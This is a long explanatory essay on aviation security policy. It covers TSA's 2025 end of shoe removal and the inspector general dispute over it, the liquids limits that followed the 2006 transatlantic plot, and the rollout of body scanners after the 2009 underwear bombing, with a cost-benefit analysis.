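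If a scanner cannot detect what is inside shoes, it could not do so in 2024 either. The gap was new only for ordinary passengers, whose shoes went through the X-ray machine until July 2025.

DHS's response to the warning is better documented, because Cuffari's letters reached Congress and then the press. On September 18, 2025, the department restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them in TSA's leadership, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. Cuffari asked Noem to lift the restriction so that his office could discuss the problem with TSA, which had to fix it. He issued the final report on November 1. DHS rules gave TSA 90 days to say whether it agreed and what it would do, but TSA did not respond by the January 30, 2026, deadline.

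Noem told lawmakers under oath that "all of the recommendations" had already been carried out. Cuffari wrote on March 4 that his office had received no written or oral evidence of this. TSA's acting head, Ha Nguyen McNeill, had testified that she read the final report in November and agreed with it, according to a letter released by Senator Tammy Duckworth's office, *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem's Reckless 'Shoes On' Airport Screening Policy*. Her testimony is hard to reconcile with TSA's exclusion from the list of 13, unless her copy left out the restricted finding.

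DHS and TSA called the inspector general's report misleading. They told reporters that they had taken all the recommended steps, that the decision followed careful risk assessments, some from earlier administrations, and that more than 1,000 covert tests showed no loss of safety. Judging the safety claim also requires knowing how many of those tests involved something hidden in a shoe and how often screeners found it.

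The *Journal*'s report in late February 2026 made the dispute public. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, asked the same day for briefings from both Cuffari and TSA. On April 3 Duckworth, an Illinois Democrat, became the first member of Congress to call for the return of shoe removal, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its "shoes-on" policy*. She wanted the rule back until TSA had fixed the problem and the inspector general had tested the fix.

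Noem had left office by then, but the policy remained. In a March statement welcoming the new secretary, Markwayne Mullin, TSA listed "Shoes On" among the past year's achievements. The policy later drew criticism from the president's own party too. At a House hearing in November 2026, Mullin told Representative Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, that the policy had never put anyone at risk (Price, 2026, *Mullin defends TSA shoes-on policy after congressman calls classified briefing 'very concerning'*).

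### Threat, detectors or patience

No public evidence shows that the threat had faded by 2025. Noem argued that defenses had improved, not that terrorists had lost interest in shoes. The absence of further shoe bombs is somewhat reassuring, particularly because many countries never had a universal shoe-removal rule, but attempts to bomb airliners are so rare that a period without one is weak evidence of a reduced threat.

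Detectors had generally improved, and TSA had added body scanners since 2006. But if the inspector general is right, some of those scanners don't cover the feet, the area that matters most for the shoe rule.

The remaining explanation, convenience, was probably the main reason TSA dropped the rule. It came first in the press release, and TSA had been exempting passengers for years before it claimed to have equipment that made removal unnecessary. Bruce Schneier, the security researcher who coined the term "security theater", would say the rule was never worth keeping. Shoe removal is on his list of measures that do not make anyone safer, in Rahmanan (2026), *An ode to America's most useless federal agency*. Jeffrey Price, an aviation professor quoted in the same article, rejects the label for screening as a whole and argues that nobody can easily count the attacks it deters. His point about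 deterrence is sound, but it would justify keeping any rule, including a useless one.

A rule can also be worth dropping when the threat and the detectors have stayed the same, if it is burdensome enough. Suppose that removing shoes and putting them back on takes 20 seconds, and two million passengers a day have to do it. Together they lose about 11,000 hours a day, or roughly four million hours a year. The true figure could be lower, since some passengers untie their shoes while they wait. This lost time has to be weighed against the chance that a body scanner will miss a bomb that an officer would have noticed on the X-ray screen. The test results that would help to estimate how often officers notice bombs and how often scanners miss them are classified.

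## Liquids limits after the 2006 transatlantic plot

On the night of August 9, 2006, British police arrested 24 people suspected of plotting to blow up airliners flying from Britain to North America. The plan was for suicide bombers to carry liquid explosive on board in soft-drink bottles. By the next day, Britain and the United States had banned almost all liquids from the cabin. TSA also made shoe removal compulsory that month, but the liquids ban was the measure aimed at the plot. A looser version of the ban is still in force at most of the world's airports.

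British police stopped the plot without any involvement from airport screeners. Their investigation was the country's biggest covert surveillance operation, according to The Irish Times' *Britons sentenced in airline bomb plot*. Officers followed the main suspects for weeks, and MI5, the domestic intelligence service, hid a camera and a microphone in the London flat where the suspects were working on the bombs.

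Officials disagreed about how close the attack was. *Liquid Explosives in Foiled U.K. Plot Expose Gaps in Security* (Goldsmith and Chakravarty, 2006) quoted a US intelligence official who thought the suspects might hold a test run within a couple of days. A British official told reporters that an attack was not imminent, since the suspects had bought no tickets and some had no passports. According to CNN (2021), Michael Hayden, who ran the CIA at the time, later said the United States had forced the British to act ahead of schedule. While Hayden was visiting Pakistan, the authorities there arrested Rashid Rauf, a British al-Qaeda operative involved in the plot, and the police in London had to act before their investigation collapsed. No plotter reached a checkpoint, so nobody knows for certain how screeners would have responded to the bottles.

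### What the trials established

Twelve people stood trial between 2008 and 2010. Juries convicted eight of conspiracy to murder and two of lesser terrorism offenses, and acquitted the other two. The Court of Appeal upheld the convictions in *Ahmed Ali & Ors, R. v* (2011), which gives the clearest account of the results.

Only three men were convicted of conspiring to bomb aircraft: Abdulla Ahmed Ali, the leader; Assad Sarwar, the bomb maker; and Tanvir Hussain, Ali's right-hand man. At the first trial they suggested that they had meant to set off an explosion at a landmark such as Parliament or an airport terminal, or in a café, killing few people or nobody. The jury found them guilty of conspiracy to murder but could not agree on whether they had targeted airliners. A second jury decided in September 2009 that they had.

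The evidence for an airline plot was strong. Ali had picked seven flights to North American cities. The group had material for about 20 bombs and had recorded suicide videos. They had altered soft-drink bottles while leaving the seals intact, so that airport security would take them for unopened drinks. They still had to finish preparing the explosive, buy tickets and assemble the bombs.

The second jury acquitted three of the recruits, Ibrahim Savant, Arafat Khan and Waheed Zaman, of planning to bomb aircraft, and a third jury convicted them on a general charge of conspiracy to murder. Their judge accepted that the leaders had not told them the target. The Irish Times described them as recruits to a plot to blow up transatlantic flights, which is accurate about the plot but implies more about the three men than the verdicts established.

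Ali, Sarwar and Hussain received life sentences with minimum terms of 40, 36 and 32 years. The judge called their plan "the most grave and wicked conspiracy ever proven within this jurisdiction" and said it had every likelihood of succeeding had the police and security services not intervened, according to RNZ's *Airline plotters jailed for up to 40 years* (2009). His opinion was informed by months of evidence, but the trial did not test whether an airport checkpoint would have stopped the plot.

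### Liquid bombs before 2006

The 2006 plotters' method, bombing airliners with liquid explosives, was almost 20 years old. In November 1987 North Korean agents destroyed Korean Air Flight 858 over the Andaman Sea with a liquid explosive in a duty-free whisky bottle, killing all 115 people on board. In December 1994 Ramzi Yousef, who had helped bomb the World Trade Center the year before, carried a liquid bomb onto Philippine Airlines Flight 434 in a bottle labeled as contact lens solution. He left it under a seat and got off at a stopover. The bomb exploded on the next leg and killed a passenger, but the plane landed.

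Yousef was rehearsing for his "Bojinka" plot, a plan to bomb about a dozen US-bound airliners. Police in Manila discovered it in January 1995 after a fire in an apartment. *Menace in a bottle* (Meckler, Ball and Bryan-Low), a *Wall Street Journal* article from the day after the British arrests were announced, names Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who later organized the September 2001 attacks, as the plot's mastermind.

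After the Bojinka plot was discovered in 1995, some airports stopped passengers from bringing liquids on board but relaxed the rule after several months, according to Meckler and colleagues. Philstar's *4-hour check-in imposed at NAIA* (2006) also mentions restrictions on liquids and aerosols that were "later eased". A small company's machine for detecting liquid explosives inside bottles attracted some interest after the plot, but no airport was using it 11 years later.

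The weakness in the equipment was also known. Cathal Flynn, a former security chief at the FAA, said an ordinary X-ray would not be effective on a sealed bottle. In March 2006 NBC News reported that undercover investigators had carried bomb-making materials through security at all 21 airports they tried. A GAO spokeswoman confirmed to Goldsmith and Chakravarty that a classified report had found vulnerabilities.

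TSA had been trying to turn its attention from blades to bombs. In late 2005 it let passengers carry small scissors and tools again, partly to free officers to look for explosives. But after Richard Reid tried to light his shoe with a match, Congress had banned cigarette lighters, though not matches. By August 2006, TSA officers were confiscating 30,000 lighters a day, and the agency was complaining about the time this took.

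Some of the official language about the British plot looks odd, because governments had known about liquid bombs since at least 1987. TSA's *Myth Busters*, a web page defending the new rule, described liquid explosives as "a novel threat", and the European Commission's *Liquids, aerosols and gels* calls the threat "newly-identified". Yet Ed Kittel, the head of TSA's explosives division, cited the Korean Air bombing in a 2008 interview on TSA's blog as proof that liquid bombs work. The plot did give governments new evidence that al-Qaeda was still interested in the method.

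### From a total ban to small bottles

On August 10, 2006, the United States banned drinks, gels, creams and aerosols from the cabin, with exceptions for baby formula and prescription medicine. For a few days, Britain made passengers put almost everything except travel documents and wallets in the hold.

TSA later said it had only two options that morning, to ban all liquids or to do nothing, because its X-ray machines could not distinguish explosives from drinks. Hawley, the head of TSA, wrote in a February 2008 blog post, *More on the Liquid Rules*, that government laboratories began testing the same day whether some amount of liquid was safe enough to allow. A commenter asked why the tests had not started sooner, since the British had been watching the suspects for months. Secrecy could explain part of the delay, but not the 11 years since Bojinka, when the same question about small amounts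 was already worth asking.

The total ban was expensive. British Airways alone canceled 1,280 flights in the first disruption, at a cost of about £40 million, although Britain's wider restrictions on hand luggage caused much of that. In the United States, passengers checked more bags, which strained airlines' baggage systems (Fortune, 2025). Kittel said the ban was "virtually unenforceable in the long-term" because of its effects on checked-bag screening and on cargo.

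On September 26, less than seven weeks after the arrests, TSA replaced the ban with what became the 3-1-1 rule, though TSA refers on its website to eight weeks of research. AviationPros' *U.S. to Relax Ban of Liquids on Planes* (2006) reported that passengers could carry liquids in containers of up to 3 ounces, in a clear zip-top bag, plus any drinks bought beyond the checkpoint. TSA later raised the limit to 3.4 ounces to match the 100 ml that other countries had adopted.

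The 3-1-1 rule relaxed a total ban on liquids, though travelers tend to remember it as the restriction. Hawley said at the time that TSA knew enough to drop the total ban, citing explosives tests by the FBI and other laboratories, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Eases Rules for Liquids, Gels in Carry-On Bags*. TravelMole's *Liquid ban on US airliners relaxed* (2006) gave another reason, pressure from airlines worried about the cost of handling more checked bags. The two explanations are compatible, since the tests indicated how far TSA could relax the ban and the burden on airlines gave it a reason to do so quickly.

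The European Union adopted its own version in October 2006, and British airports switched to it on November 6. A passenger may carry containers of up to 100 ml in one transparent, resealable one-liter bag. Medicines, baby food and food for special diets are exempt. Duty-free purchases are also exempt if the shop seals them in a tamper-evident bag with the receipt inside. The seal guards against a bomb like the one on the Korean Air flight, which was in a duty-free bottle.

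TSA had consulted European and other governments while writing the rule, and it spread quickly. According to TSA's web page, 67 countries had adopted it in 2007, and Hawley put the number at more than 80 in February 2008. Reactive rules seldom spread so widely. Unlike the US shoe rule, the liquids limit soon applied at the airport where the attack that prompted it was supposed to begin, Heathrow.

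### Where the plotters meant to mix the explosive

Many people believe that the plotters intended to bring separate ingredients through security and mix them on the plane. The idea goes back to the first day, August 10, when US Homeland Security Secretary Michael Chertoff told a press conference that the plotters might have planned to mix liquids in flight, as Goldsmith and Chakravarty reported.

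He was wrong about the plan. Kittel, whose staff had analyzed and tested the plotters' explosive, said on TSA's blog that they meant to prepare the liquid at their safe house and put it into the drink bottles before they left for the airport. The bombers would have carried the other parts of each bomb through the checkpoint separately, disguised as ordinary belongings, and connected them afterward. They did intend to assemble the bombs past security, which probably helps the confusion persist, but they would already have made the explosive.

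The plotters were not relying on making a liquid explosive in an airplane lavatory, which undercuts a popular argument against the liquids rule even if its chemistry is right. Critics said chemists had shown that making one there was practically impossible, and concluded that the plot was a fantasy. Several readers made this argument under Hawley's post, and one called the plot "a hollywood version of events". Kittel said that the United States, Britain and other European partners had each tested the mixture and found that it worked.

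The limit applies to the container because a screener in 2006 had no quick way to tell what was inside a bottle but could easily see how big it was. The plotters' drink bottles held 500 ml, according to press reports of the trial, so a 100 ml limit would have stopped the bottles without a screener having to recognize the explosive. Officers also take away large tubes that are nearly empty because the rule, as Kittel put it, is about the container's ability to hold an explosive, not its original contents.

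The liquids limit would have helped only if a bottle was in a bag or an officer could see it. Doug Laird, an aviation-security consultant, pointed out the day after the arrests that a passenger could hide liquids under clothing, where a metal detector would miss them. He wanted body scanners as well, but most US passengers would not encounter them for several years.

### Hawley's case for 100 ml

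Hawley wrote his 2008 post in reply to Jon Stokes, an editor at the technology site Ars Technica, who had asked what the rule was for. Hawley argued that because no checkpoint can detect everything, the aim is to make an attack so complicated that an intelligent enemy will expect it to fail and give up.

Hawley said a 100 ml container limits the effect of an explosion and may even prevent one. The figure came from tests meant to find an amount below which any liquid posed little risk. The government has not released the results, so the public has to take the figure on trust.

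The plastic bag limits how many small bottles a passenger can carry. Hawley added that it collects vapor, which makes it easier to detect an explosive without opening each bottle. But TSA had few vapor detectors. According to its web page, it hoped to have just over 200 hand-held ones nationwide by the fall of 2007, so at most checkpoints the vapor would not have helped screeners.

Hawley also argued that a liquid bomb would be hard to mix in an airport or on a plane. In recent tests, a national laboratory with the best scientists and equipment had needed several tries to get a test mixture even to ignite, and an attacker would have less skill, space and time. Terrorist groups prefer to have an expert build the bomb and hand it to a recruit with no record. Hawley thought they had learned from Reid, who could not set off even a finished device.

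Finally, taking liquids out of a bag gives the officer a better look at the liquids and the rest of the bag. This benefit comes from separating the liquids, so TSA could have had it with a limit of 500 ml or with no limit at all.

Hawley also had to explain why he did not keep the total ban. He said that small amounts were safe enough and that a ban would push many more bags into the hold, which would cause other problems. Passengers with larger bottles of medicine had to speak to an officer, who could test the contents. That was sensible, but it partly supports the critics, because it means TSA could already check a bottle of any size, though too slowly to do it for everyone.

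### Could several people pool their bottles?

Because each passenger may carry a bag of small bottles, several passengers could combine their liquids after screening. Hawley called this problem "the tough one" and said part of the answer was classified.

Hawley's answer was mostly about how hard it would be to make an explosive beyond the checkpoint. Within hours, readers saw that a later group could make the explosive at home, as the 2006 plotters had planned to do, and then divide the finished liquid among permitted containers. One reader complained that, on Hawley's account, terrorists were clever enough to build a laboratory past security but too lazy to pour small bottles into a big one.

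A member of TSA's blog team, who signed himself Chance, tried to restate the argument that terrorists like simple methods, that liquid explosives are not simple, and that the 3-1-1 rule makes them even more complicated. Readers were not satisfied, and one replied that there is nothing complex about pouring a liquid from one container into another.

TSA had two better replies. It said on its web page that it and its foreign partners had considered pooling and judged it no significant threat, because liquid explosives are so volatile. Handling such a liquid repeatedly in a crowded terminal would be dangerous for the attacker. Hawley also said that smuggled liquid would still have to end up in the right kind of container. How much these obstacles matter is a technical question answered in the classified tests.

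Kittel correctly noted that investigators had seen no sign that the 2006 plotters meant to combine smaller bottles. This proves very little, because there was no limit on bottle size in August 2006 and the plotters had no reason to combine bottles. An adaptive attacker would consider doing so only after governments had announced the rule.

Still, pooling liquids would require a terrorist group to use more people, or make more trips, for each bomb. Each extra participant might be under police surveillance or might lose his nerve. The surveillance that uncovered the 2006 plot relied on this kind of exposure. A group the size of Ali's would have had to plan fewer devices if each one needed several carriers.

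Hawley's reply therefore holds up if the rule is meant to make an attack harder and smaller. It does not show that pooling would fail, which is what many readers wanted and what the flat wording of the limit seems to imply. He seems to have known that the limit was not enough on its own, since much of his answer lists other measures, such as dog teams, officers trained to watch behavior, undercover patrols and closer checks on goods delivered to airport shops.

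The readers raised two further complaints. They asked why officers threw confiscated bottles into an open bin beside the line if the bottles might be bombs. TSA reasoned that almost every bottle is harmless and that the rule only has to keep the rare dangerous one off the plane. This is coherent, but a bomb in the bin would still be close to many people. The readers also objected that TSA had singled out liquids when solid and powdered explosives were at least as dangerous. They had a point, and governments did not begin to restrict powders until more than a decade later.

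### What al-Qaeda did next

Rashid Rauf, the operative whose arrest in Pakistan had set off the raids in London, escaped from custody in December 2007 and resumed his work as an operative. The Combating Terrorism Center's *A Biography of Rashid Rauf* draws on a report that European and US security services believe he wrote for al-Qaeda. In that report, he explains how he and a senior organizer came to choose liquid explosives for use on planes. The disguised bottles show that the plotters had also planned carefully for the checkpoint.

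After 2006, the known plots connected with Rauf were aimed at targets on the ground. He met the men who planned to bomb the New York subway in 2009, and British security services believe he devised a plan for an attack in a city in northern England. He reportedly died in a US drone strike in November 2008, before police uncovered either plot. These plots are poor evidence that the liquids limits pushed him from planes to easier targets, because he had already helped to direct the bombings on London's public transport in July 2005, a year before the limits were introduced.

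The next bomber to board a US-bound airliner, in December 2009, hid his device in his underwear and carried no large bottle that the 3-1-1 rule could have caught. This is also consistent with displacement, but underwear was just as good a hiding place in 2005, when passengers could still carry bottles of any size. The arrests may have done more than the rule to deter al-Qaeda from using liquids, since they deprived it of a bomb maker and an entire cell. No published study separates the effect of the arrests from that of the rule, and there are probably too few plots for one to do so.

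### Twenty years of waiting for a scanner

The limit was supposed to be temporary. The European Commission says it intended to lift the restriction once suitable technology for screening liquids became readily available. TSA planned to keep its own rule until it could put liquid-explosives detectors in every checkpoint lane. In February 2008, TSA administrator Kip Hawley told readers to "think early 2009" for a technological solution.

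The eventual solution was the CT scanner, which can flag a suspicious liquid directly, whereas the 100 ml limit uses bottle size as a substitute for knowing what is inside. Airports already used CT for checked bags in 2006, and the day after the arrests Laird called for it at every passenger checkpoint. Meckler and colleagues reported that the machines' size was an obstacle because they would take up valuable space. Price was another obstacle, as a basic X-ray machine then cost only about $35,000.

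Europe tried to lift the limit in stages. In March 2013 the Commission required airports to use special equipment, by the end of January 2014, to screen liquids they had exempted from the limit, including duty-free bottles in sealed bags and liquid medicines. This closed a gap in the limit without relaxing it. A second stage would follow if the first went well and the member states agreed.

Most passengers noticed no difference for years. Britain set its airports a deadline for installing CT scanners, which would allow them to drop the 100 ml limit. *UK Airports Receive Extension for CT Security Scanner Installation* (Swanson, 2024) reported that the government extended the deadline in April 2024. An airport has to replace the machines in many lanes, and until it has finished, the liquids allowance may depend on which lane a passenger joins.

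More European airports relaxed the 100 ml limit in 2026. Zurich raised its limit to 2 liters after putting CT scanners in all 26 of its lanes (Adams, *Zurich Airport Raises Liquid Limit to 2 Litres from June 26*, 2026). Shannon Airport in Ireland also ended its 100 ml limit (Claffey, *Shannon Airport ends 100ml liquid limit for passenger hand luggage*, 2026), raising it to 2 liters (Falconer, *Shannon Airport raises hand luggage liquid limit to 2 litres*, 2026). A German airport, apparently Munich, was about to drop the rule at all its checkpoints, according to n-tv's *An diesem Flughafen fällt die 100-Milliliter-Regel fürs Handgepäck ganz weg* (2026). But in August, Su warned travelers that many European airports were keeping the old limit (*Valiz hazırlarken dikkat! Uçak yolculuğunda 100 ml kuralı değişiyor*, 2026).

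| Where | Limit on ordinary liquids in late 2026 | What the checkpoint relies on |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.4 ounces (100 ml) per container | Size of the container |
| Zurich | 2 liters, for passengers starting their trip there | CT scanners in every lane |
| Shannon | 2 liters | Upgraded screening equipment |
| Many other European airports | 100 ml per container | Size of the container |

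From 2006 a traveler could expect much the same liquids rule almost everywhere, which Kittel had considered one of the main achievements of 3-1-1. Now that the rules vary between airports, a bottle that is allowed on the way out may be banned on the way home. Zurich's new allowance is for passengers starting their journey there, so people changing planes cannot assume it applies to them.

Europe's gradual lifting of the liquids limit is easier to defend than the end of shoe removal in the United States, which took effect everywhere at once although some body scanners reportedly could not check shoes. Zurich waited until every lane had a scanner that could examine a large bottle. Passengers there have gained convenience without reopening the gap that the 2006 plotters meant to use, provided the scanners work as intended. If the scanners fail, an attacker could bring through far more liquid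 than the 100 ml limit allowed.

The United States has moved more slowly. In September 2026 officials said some PreCheck members might soon be able to bring full water bottles through security. TSA was not ready to lift its other liquid limits, and the 3.4-ounce rule stayed in effect, according to CBS News' *Some TSA PreCheck travelers may be able to bring full water bottles*. The proposal is part of a plan to add PreCheck lanes with 3D luggage scanners, which officials expected to take about a year to introduce, according to ABC11's *TSA considering allowing some travelers to bring water bottles through security* (2026).

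Zurich relies on the scanner alone, while TSA's plan would also require PreCheck's background check. One likely reason is the shortage of CT scanners, since PreCheck lanes are a convenient place to put the machines TSA has. The agency may also want a second safeguard while it learns how well the scanners perform on full bottles. But if a terrorist group recruited a PreCheck member, the flight's safety would still depend on the scanner.

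## Body scanners after the December 2009 underwear bomb

On December 25, 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to blow up Northwest Airlines Flight 253 as it approached Detroit from Amsterdam with 290 people aboard. He had hidden the bomb in his underwear. Like Richard Reid's shoe bomb, it was non-metallic and was worn on the body, so neither the metal detector nor the baggage X-ray could find it. A pat-down might have found it, but passengers who don't set off the metal detector seldom get one. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Would-be bomber of jetliner gets life sentence* (2012), he had also worn the bomb on his earlier flight to Amsterdam, so it had already gone undetected in Nigeria.

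About 20 minutes before landing, Abdulmutallab pulled a blanket over himself and tried to set off the bomb. It caught fire but did not explode, and the fire injured him and two other passengers, according to the White House (2010). Passengers and crew overpowered him and put out the flames. He pleaded guilty on the second day of his trial and was sentenced to life in prison (U.S. Department of Justice, *Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab Sentenced to Life in Prison*). Earlier in 2009 he had stayed in Yemen with Anwar al-Awlaki, an American-born cleric. Al-Awlaki and others in al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula (AQAP), the group's Yemen-based branch, reportedly helped him prepare the attack.

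### What officials knew beforehand

On November 18, five weeks before the attack, Abdulmutallab's father told US embassy officials in Nigeria that he feared his son had fallen under the influence of extremists and planned to go to Yemen, according to the Christian Science Monitor article *John Brennan*. Officials added the son's name to the government's largest database of possible terrorists, but not to the watchlist used to screen travelers.

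*Homeland Security* (Larence and Lord, 2010), a GAO statement to Congress, explains why Abdulmutallab was not on the watchlist. The National Counterterrorism Center, which nominates most names for the list, judged that the State Department's report on him did not meet the standard for inclusion. The report did not mention that the information came from his father. The White House review concluded that US agencies had enough information between them to uncover the plot and possibly stop it, but that analysts had failed to connect it.

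Adding one more name to a watchlist would have cost far less than buying hundreds of scanners. But a watchlist works only against people already under suspicion, while a scanner can find hidden objects without anyone knowing who the passenger is.

The method of attack also predated 2009. In August 2004 suicide bombers destroyed two Russian airliners that had left Moscow, killing about 90 people. TSA responded the next month by having screeners pat down more passengers. That same year the 9/11 Commission recommended that TSA prioritize detecting explosives on passengers, and Congress put the recommendation into law, according to the Congressional Research Service.

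There was a warning in August 2009, four months before Flight 253, when an AQAP member got close to Prince Mohammed bin Nayef, Saudi Arabia's counterterrorism chief, by pretending he wanted to surrender, then set off a bomb hidden on or inside his own body. The bomber died and the prince survived. Accounts differed on whether the bomb had been in the bomber's underwear or inside his body, which matters because body scanners show only what is outside the skin.

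TSA had therefore known about the gap for at least five years. It had been testing body scanners at airports since 2007 and already planned to buy hundreds of them when the attack on Flight 253 made the purchase urgent.

### The puffers

The body scanner was TSA's second attempt at a machine to check passengers for hidden explosives. The first was the "puffer", a walk-through trace-detection portal that TSA began testing in 2004. TSA officials told GAO that they had rushed puffers into airports because of the Russian bombings.

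GAO's *Aviation Security* (2009) describes how badly the puffer program went. Tests in 2004 and 2005 suggested that early models were unreliable. TSA tested the machines against only some of its 157 requirements and could not tell GAO which ones. For some field tests, the manufacturers supplied machines set up differently from those TSA had tested in the laboratory. The manufacturers then needed more than six months to recreate the versions that had passed, and during those months TSA decided to award General Electric a contract without competition. The agency began installing puffers in July 2005, intending to fix the problems later.

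TSA bought 207 puffers and installed 101 at 36 airports before it stopped installing them in June 2006. General Electric's model was supposed to run for at least 1,460 hours between serious breakdowns, but it averaged 559. Dirt and humidity damaged the machines at some airports, and they used up filters faster than expected. TSA had tried the puffers at several airports for several months without noticing the breakdowns, partly because it had collected too little data.

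By the end of 2009, TSA had withdrawn all but nine puffers from airports. GAO concluded that nobody had shown they made checkpoints more secure. A longer trial would probably have revealed the breakdowns before TSA bought 207 machines. The agency's haste is understandable, since another suicide bomber might have struck during the trial, but an unreliable machine would have offered little protection.

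### How a scanner forms an image

TSA bought two types of body scanner. Both send out energy that passes through clothing and bounces off the skin or anything lying against it. A computer turns the returning energy into an image in which a hidden object may stand out from the shape of the body.

A millimeter-wave scanner rotates two antennas around the passenger that beam radio waves at the body. A computer uses the reflections to build a three-dimensional image that looks like a fuzzy photographic negative. A backscatter scanner sweeps a narrow, weak X-ray beam over the body and records the X-rays that bounce back, whereas a medical X-ray records those that pass through and so shows the inside of the body. The backscatter scanner produces front and back views, which TSA filtered to resemble chalk drawings.

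At first an officer had to examine each image. To protect privacy, this officer sat in a closed room and never saw the passenger, while the officer at the checkpoint never saw the image. If the officer viewing the image noticed something, the checkpoint officer patted down that part of the body. Producing and reading an image took about 20 seconds, compared with two minutes for a full pat-down.

### From 878 scanners to 1,800 and back

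Before the attack, TSA planned to install 878 scanners by 2014 and to use them only for passengers selected for a second search. In March 2010, Lord told Congress that TSA now wanted 1,800 and would use them for the first search wherever it could (*Aviation Security*, 2010).

Each scanner cost about $170,000, so the additional 922 would cost roughly $157 million to buy. GAO estimated that staffing them would cost about $2.4 billion, or 15 times the purchase price, based on a yearly staffing cost of $369,764 per machine and an expected life of seven years.

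Lord also told Congress that it "remains unclear" whether a scanner would have detected Abdulmutallab's bomb. TSA said scanners had performed as well as pat-downs in airport tests completed at the end of 2009, but the results were classified and GAO was still checking them. In October 2009 GAO had reported that TSA had not yet studied how a terrorist might evade the scanners. TSA also had not compared the scanners' costs with their benefits, and said its department's purchasing rules did not require it to.

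Buying scanners could still have been the right decision despite the uncertainty, because a metal detector had no chance of finding the bomb and even a moderately reliable scanner would have been an improvement. But a scanner that finds nine such bombs in ten is worth much more than one that finds three in ten, and Congress was being asked to pay for 1,800 scanners before GAO could say which rate was closer to the truth.

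TSA never installed that many. It cut its target to 1,250 in 2012 and planned a further cut in 2013, to 878, according to GAO's *Advanced Imaging Technology* (2014). The main reason was that PreCheck and other forms of lighter screening had reduced the need for scanners. TSA had also planned on 878 before the attack. About 740 were in place by March 2014, and TSA (2016) put the number at 793. The attack led TSA to install scanners faster and use them earlier in the search, but not to install more than it had already planned.

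### The generic outline

Many passengers disliked having a stranger look at an image of their body under their clothes. The American Civil Liberties Union asked Congress to ban scanners as a routine first search. Polls cited by TSA found that 75 to 80 percent of Americans supported using the scanners. Some women complained that officers had sent them through the machine, sometimes repeatedly, because of their looks. TSA replied that scanning passengers several times was not its policy.

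In 2011 TSA began installing automatic target recognition, software that examines the image so that an officer in a closed viewing room no longer has to. It marks each irregular contour, pattern or shape with a box on a generic outline of a person, which appears on a screen that the passenger can also see. If the software finds nothing, the screen turns green and displays "OK".

In 2012 Congress required the software, with a deadline that TSA later extended to June 2013. Only the millimeter-wave scanners could run it, so TSA removed the backscatter scanners from its checkpoints by May 2013, at a cost of $1.9 million.

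Many travelers had worried more about the X-rays. In April 2010 four scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, wrote to the White House that the dose to the skin might be dangerously high because the beam's energy was concentrated there. TSA and the Food and Drug Administration rejected this, and a National Academies study in 2015 confirmed that the doses were within the US safety standard. The Department of Homeland Security compared the dose from one scan to the natural radiation a passenger receives in two minutes of flight.

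The European Union nevertheless banned X-ray body scanners at its airports in November 2011. Its scientific committee later judged the risk to each person to be close to zero but said the possible effect on the population "cannot be ignored". This is consistent with the American findings, because a tiny risk repeated over hundreds of millions of scans could still cause some cancers. TSA said it removed its backscatter machines because of their software, though the Congressional Research Service thought public fear of radiation may already have led the agency to favor millimeter-wave models.

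Replacing the revealing image with an outline solved most of the privacy problem but created more work at the checkpoint. In laboratory tests, the software raised more false alarms than human viewers had. It raised them more often for overweight passengers than for those of normal weight, and more often for people wearing turbans or wigs. Because an alarm usually leads to a pat-down, the change made these passengers more likely than others to be patted down.

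The scanners could record how often they raised an alarm and where on the body, but GAO found that TSA headquarters did not collect this information. It also found that TSA judged the scanners by laboratory tests that left out the officers, who had to find the bomb after an alarm and had done poorly in covert tests before the scanners arrived. TSA required airports to run regular drills with fake bombs, yet almost half of the airports with scanners reported no drills on them between March 2011 and February 2013.

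### The lawsuit

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, challenged the scanners in court. Its main success was the July 2011 order that made TSA ask for public comment. TSA had argued that it did not need to, because passengers already had to submit to whatever screening was in force. The judges disagreed, reasoning that a machine that produces an image of an unclothed passenger intrudes on privacy in a way that a metal detector does not.

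The group lost its larger claim that the scanners violated the Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches. The court held that the need to find explosives outweighed the intrusion, partly because TSA blurred and deleted the images. It also rejected three later petitions to make TSA move faster.

The court had required public comment because of the revealing images, but TSA had replaced them with the generic outline by the time it issued the final rule in 2016. Thousands of people commented, many of them opposed to the scanners. The main changes to the text were a clearer definition of a scanner and a requirement to use the outline software, both taken from the law Congress had passed in 2012.

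The rule also gave passengers less choice than they had expected. TSA had always let people choose a pat-down instead of a scan, and about one percent did. The final version says only that passengers may "generally" choose a pat-down.

### What the break-even figure means

TSA estimated that the scanners would cost $2.1 billion from 2008 through 2017. Staff accounted for about $1.26 billion of this, equipment for $548 million and training for $307 million. TSA valued passengers' lost time at only $29 million because it counted just the extra time of people who chose a pat-down.

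The agency could not put a value on the benefits, since nobody knows how many attacks the scanners prevent. It calculated instead how many they would have to prevent to pay for themselves:

years between prevented attacks = (people on board × value of a life + cost of the plane and emergency response) ÷ yearly cost of the scanners

An Airbus A320, for example, holds 156 passengers and crew and flies about 85 percent full, so a bombing would kill about 133 people. TSA valued each life at $9.1 million, the Department of Transportation's figure, which gives a loss of $1,207 million. The plane and the emergency response add $98 million, bringing the total to $1,305 million. The scanners cost $204.57 million a year when their cost is spread evenly over the ten years, so they break even if they prevent one such bombing every 6.4 years.

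| Aircraft | Loss from one bombing | Years between prevented attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737-700 | $1.08 billion | 5.25 |
| Airbus A320 | $1.31 billion | 6.38 |
| Boeing 737-800 | $1.43 billion | 7.01 |
| Boeing 777-200 | $2.79 billion | 13.64 |
| Airbus A380 | $4.81 billion | 23.52 |

TSA summarized the result as one prevented attack every 5.25 to 23.5 years. The range reflects the size of the plane, not how well scanners work. TSA described the scenario as a bomb on a domestic flight, but the two largest planes typically fly international routes, so the relevant figure for most domestic flights is five to seven years.

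An attack counts as prevented only if it would have succeeded without the scanners. Suppose that half of all bombs fail anyway, as Reid's and Abdulmutallab's did, and that scanners stop half of the rest. The scanners would then prevent one attack for every four attempts, and someone would have to try to bomb an A320 every 1.6 years for them to break even. If some of the bombers they stop go on to attack a train station instead, the benefit is smaller.

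A successful bombing would frighten people away from flying and damage the wider economy. TSA did not count these effects in its calculation, so it considered its estimate of the benefits too low. It also did not count the loss of privacy against the scanners.

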